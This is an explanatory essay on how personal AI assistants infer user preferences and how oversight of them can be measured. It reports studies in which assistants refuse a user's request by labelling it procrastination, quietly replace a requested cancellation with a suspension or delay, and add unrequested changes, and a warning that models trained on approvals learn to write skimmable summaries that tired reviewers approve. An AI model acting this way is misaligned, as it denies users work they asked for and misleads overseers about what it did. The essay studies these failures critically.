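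| Possible rule | Colleague's call, Tuesday at 6 pm | Supplier's call, Friday at 11 am |
|---|---|---|
| Don't accept calls after 5 pm | Leave it to the user | Accept |
| Don't accept calls from this supplier | Accept | Leave it to the user |
| Keep this Thursday evening free | Accept | Accept |

The assistant doesn't need to know which rule is right until it gets an invitation that only some of the rules allow it to accept. If the next invitation is from a colleague at 10 am, all three rules allow it to accept. When the Tuesday invitation arrives, the assistant should ask her whether the problem was the hour, the supplier or just that evening. If such an invitation is likely to be weeks away, it is better to ask at once, while she still remembers.

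The assistant could also learn by trial and error. Suppose it gives the three rules probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, in table order. It accepts the Tuesday call, and she cancels that too. If she would cancel with probability 0.9 under the first rule and 0.05 under the others, the probability of the first rule rises to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.01 + 0.025), or about 89%. But she has now had to cancel on two people, which the assistant could have prevented by asking her one question.

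Until she answers, the assistant can safely ask about anything one of the rules might cover. Declining the calls on her behalf would be less safe, because it would be a new action based on a guess. The assistant also needs her consent before it adopts any rule that widens its authority.

Weber and Taneja's system stores corrections as examples that guide later work, and gives a human correction about three times the weight of an automatic comparison. This is reasonable for matters of style, but if the correction was a special case, the extra weight makes the misunderstanding harder to correct. The user should therefore be able to see and delete what the assistant has learned.

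### When old patterns override a new wish

A correctly learned pattern can cause problems when the user wants something else. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) studies assistants that put their picture of a user ahead of her current instruction without her permission. In one public report, a user asked for one more image prompt and called it a final attempt. The assistant listed the day's earlier "final" attempts, described the requests as procrastination and refused.

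Yang tested this with six models. Each spent ten rounds discussing a manager's decision to remove a senior employee. The manager then asked for a message that went against the view reached in the discussion, such as an offer to reinstate the employee. The models wrote a usable message in 197 of 270 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 4 of its 45 runs and GPT-5.5 in all 45. Five of the models also received the same requests without the earlier conversation and wrote all 130 messages, so the requests alone don't explain the failures.

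The model sometimes wrote the message without fully following the instruction. Of the 197 messages, 71 contained changes that the manager hadn't requested, such as an added apology. In another test, a company founder decided during the conversation not to take the company public, and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 responses carried out the decision. In 36, the model wrote an email that announced a pause or delay instead.

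Yang then studied how people respond to such substitutions. In an online experiment, 360 people managed an imaginary $10,000 investment and worked with an assistant on a letter supporting it. After another investor pulled out, they told the assistant to write a letter cancelling their own investment. Yang had scripted all the assistant's replies.

For 60 participants, the assistant wrote a letter that suspended the investment instead of cancelling it, without pointing out the change. Forty-five of them (75%) sent it. Of those, 34 said afterwards that they wanted a suspension, but 11 said they still wanted to cancel. Participants thought this assistant questioned their decision hardly more than one that simply obeyed (2.57 against 2.52 out of 7). Yang asked what they wanted only after they had sent the letter, so nobody knows how many noticed the substitution and accepted it.

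When the assistant first asked whether people wanted to hear its view, the letters stayed faithful, but 60.7% of people sent the cancellation letter, compared with 88.3% when it obeyed at once. This isn't necessarily a bad result, because some people may have been glad to reconsider. But an assistant that raises old preferences every time its user changes her plans will discourage her from changing them.

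The participants had no real money at stake and couldn't edit the letter directly. The manager in the model tests never explained the change of mind, which may have made it look like a mistake. The tests also used long conversations, so they don't show how often this happens with assistants that store memories for months.

Even so, the results support giving a current instruction priority over a pattern the assistant has inferred. If the user has always chosen aisle seats and now asks for a window, the assistant should book the window. But a new request should not automatically override an explicit rule. Yang describes a programmer who told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code, because he wanted to learn. When he later asked for a complete piece of code, the assistant refused, and the programmer was delighted. In such a conflict, the assistant should mention the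 rule and ask whether to make an exception.

### Why few overrides don't prove satisfaction

An assistant's override rate can fall because its user is noticing fewer errors, so a falling rate doesn't prove that the assistant has learned what she wants. Suppose the assistant makes 20 errors in every 1,000 actions, and the user reverses each one she notices. If she notices 60% of them, she reverses 12. If she becomes less attentive and notices only 13.6%, she reverses about 3. The override rate has fallen by about three quarters, although the assistant makes as many errors as before.

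She may also leave a mistake in place because reversing it is too much trouble or it is too late. Some mistakes are also hard to recognise. Mittal and colleagues found that people who had never experienced a particular failure rated it harder to notice than people who had experienced it did. A new user may therefore override few actions because she doesn't yet know what to look for.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that training can make this worse. If a developer treats approvals as evidence of success, the model can learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim and that tired people will approve. They present this as a risk and haven't measured how often it happens.

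Reported trust is also a poor substitute, because a high trust score doesn't show that a user wants less control. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) recorded 392 decisions about whether to use an AI system's help. When people reported high trust, they still chose to check the result or rejected the help 79.3% of the time.

A better measure is the error rate in a random sample, adjusted for how many errors the user misses. Mitchell and colleagues suggest estimating the number missed by planting known errors, and Weber and Taneja also recommend occasional planted checks. A personal assistant shouldn't send a wrong email as a test, but it could include a fictitious entry in its digest, such as a cancelled dinner, and reveal the test as soon as the user responds or closes the digest. The user should agree to this in advance, because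 otherwise the assistant would be giving her false reports.

If she catches 12 of 20 planted errors, her catch rate is about 60%. If she also finds three real errors in 300 sampled actions, the sample probably contains about five, an error rate of 1.7%. With only 20 tests, though, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%.

The software can also record how long she spends on each review. If the time falls while the actions become more complicated, she may be skimming. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people can misuse data about attention, for instance to judge employees. In a personal assistant, such data should stay with the user. The software could also pick a few actions each month that she did not reverse and ask, "Would you want this done again without being asked?" Her answers would reveal some that she regrets.

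### Control that people feel and control that works

People are more willing to rely on an imperfect system when they can change its results. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018), participants predicted how students had done on a mathematics test and earned more for accurate predictions. They could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by an average of 17.5 percentiles. When they had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, 32% chose it, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

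The size of the adjustment hardly mattered. In a second experiment, 47% chose the model when they couldn't change it, compared with 71% when they could adjust it by 10 percentiles, 71% by 5 and 68% by 2. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, found that allowing adjustments had a similar effect with forecasts of bicycle rentals, where 51.1% chose the model when they couldn't adjust it and 73.9% when they could. Showing people how the model worked made no significant difference to their choice.

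For an assistant, this is a reason to let the user edit a draft or change a proposed time, even if she rarely does. But it also means a company could win acceptance with controls that do very little. A limit of 2 percentiles is tiny for a model that is off by 17.5. A user might feel in charge because she can choose the tone of her assistant's emails, even though she can't stop it from sending them. Yan's participants felt equally in control whether their settings blocked most of the overreach or much less of it.

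In the forecasting experiments, Dietvorst and colleagues found that giving people slight control over a model's forecasts improved their results, because it led more of them to use a model that was better than their own judgement. In a third experiment, people who chose limited adjustments were off by an average of 17.9 percentiles, compared with 20.3 for those who chose to adjust freely. But a test score has a correct answer that the model may predict better than a person can. Whether to accept half a deposit from a landlord is for the user to decide, so accuracy doesn't justify an assistant restricting her changes.

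Developers can test whether a control works by using it and checking what the assistant does. They could set sending email to "never", give the assistant 100 varied tasks that invite it to send one, and count the emails that leave the account. Even if none do, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%.
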